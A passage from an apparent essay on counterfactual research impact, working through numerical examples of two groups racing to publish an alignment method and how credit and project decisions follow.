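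Once A has published, B's counterfactual impact is 0, so the laboratory that employs B should move the group to another project. Before then, B's project insures against A's failure. If A has a 30 percent chance of failing, B's project is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 with a baseline date of year 3, but 0.3 × 80 = 24 with a baseline date of year 10. The laboratory therefore needs to estimate the baseline date, and should keep the project going for longer if AI systems are unlikely to solve the problem soon. A's laboratory also has to consider whether the method is beneficial or harmful. Until B publishes, each six months of delay loses 5 units of benefit if the method is beneficial and prevents 5 units of harm if it isn't.

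A researcher in group A can't claim the whole 20 just because the group can. If a colleague would have finished her part three months later, her impact is 2.5. A researcher in group B who is choosing her next project should ignore the 6.67, since staying would add no new alignment method. She might still deserve some reward for her past work, since it protected the field against A's failure.
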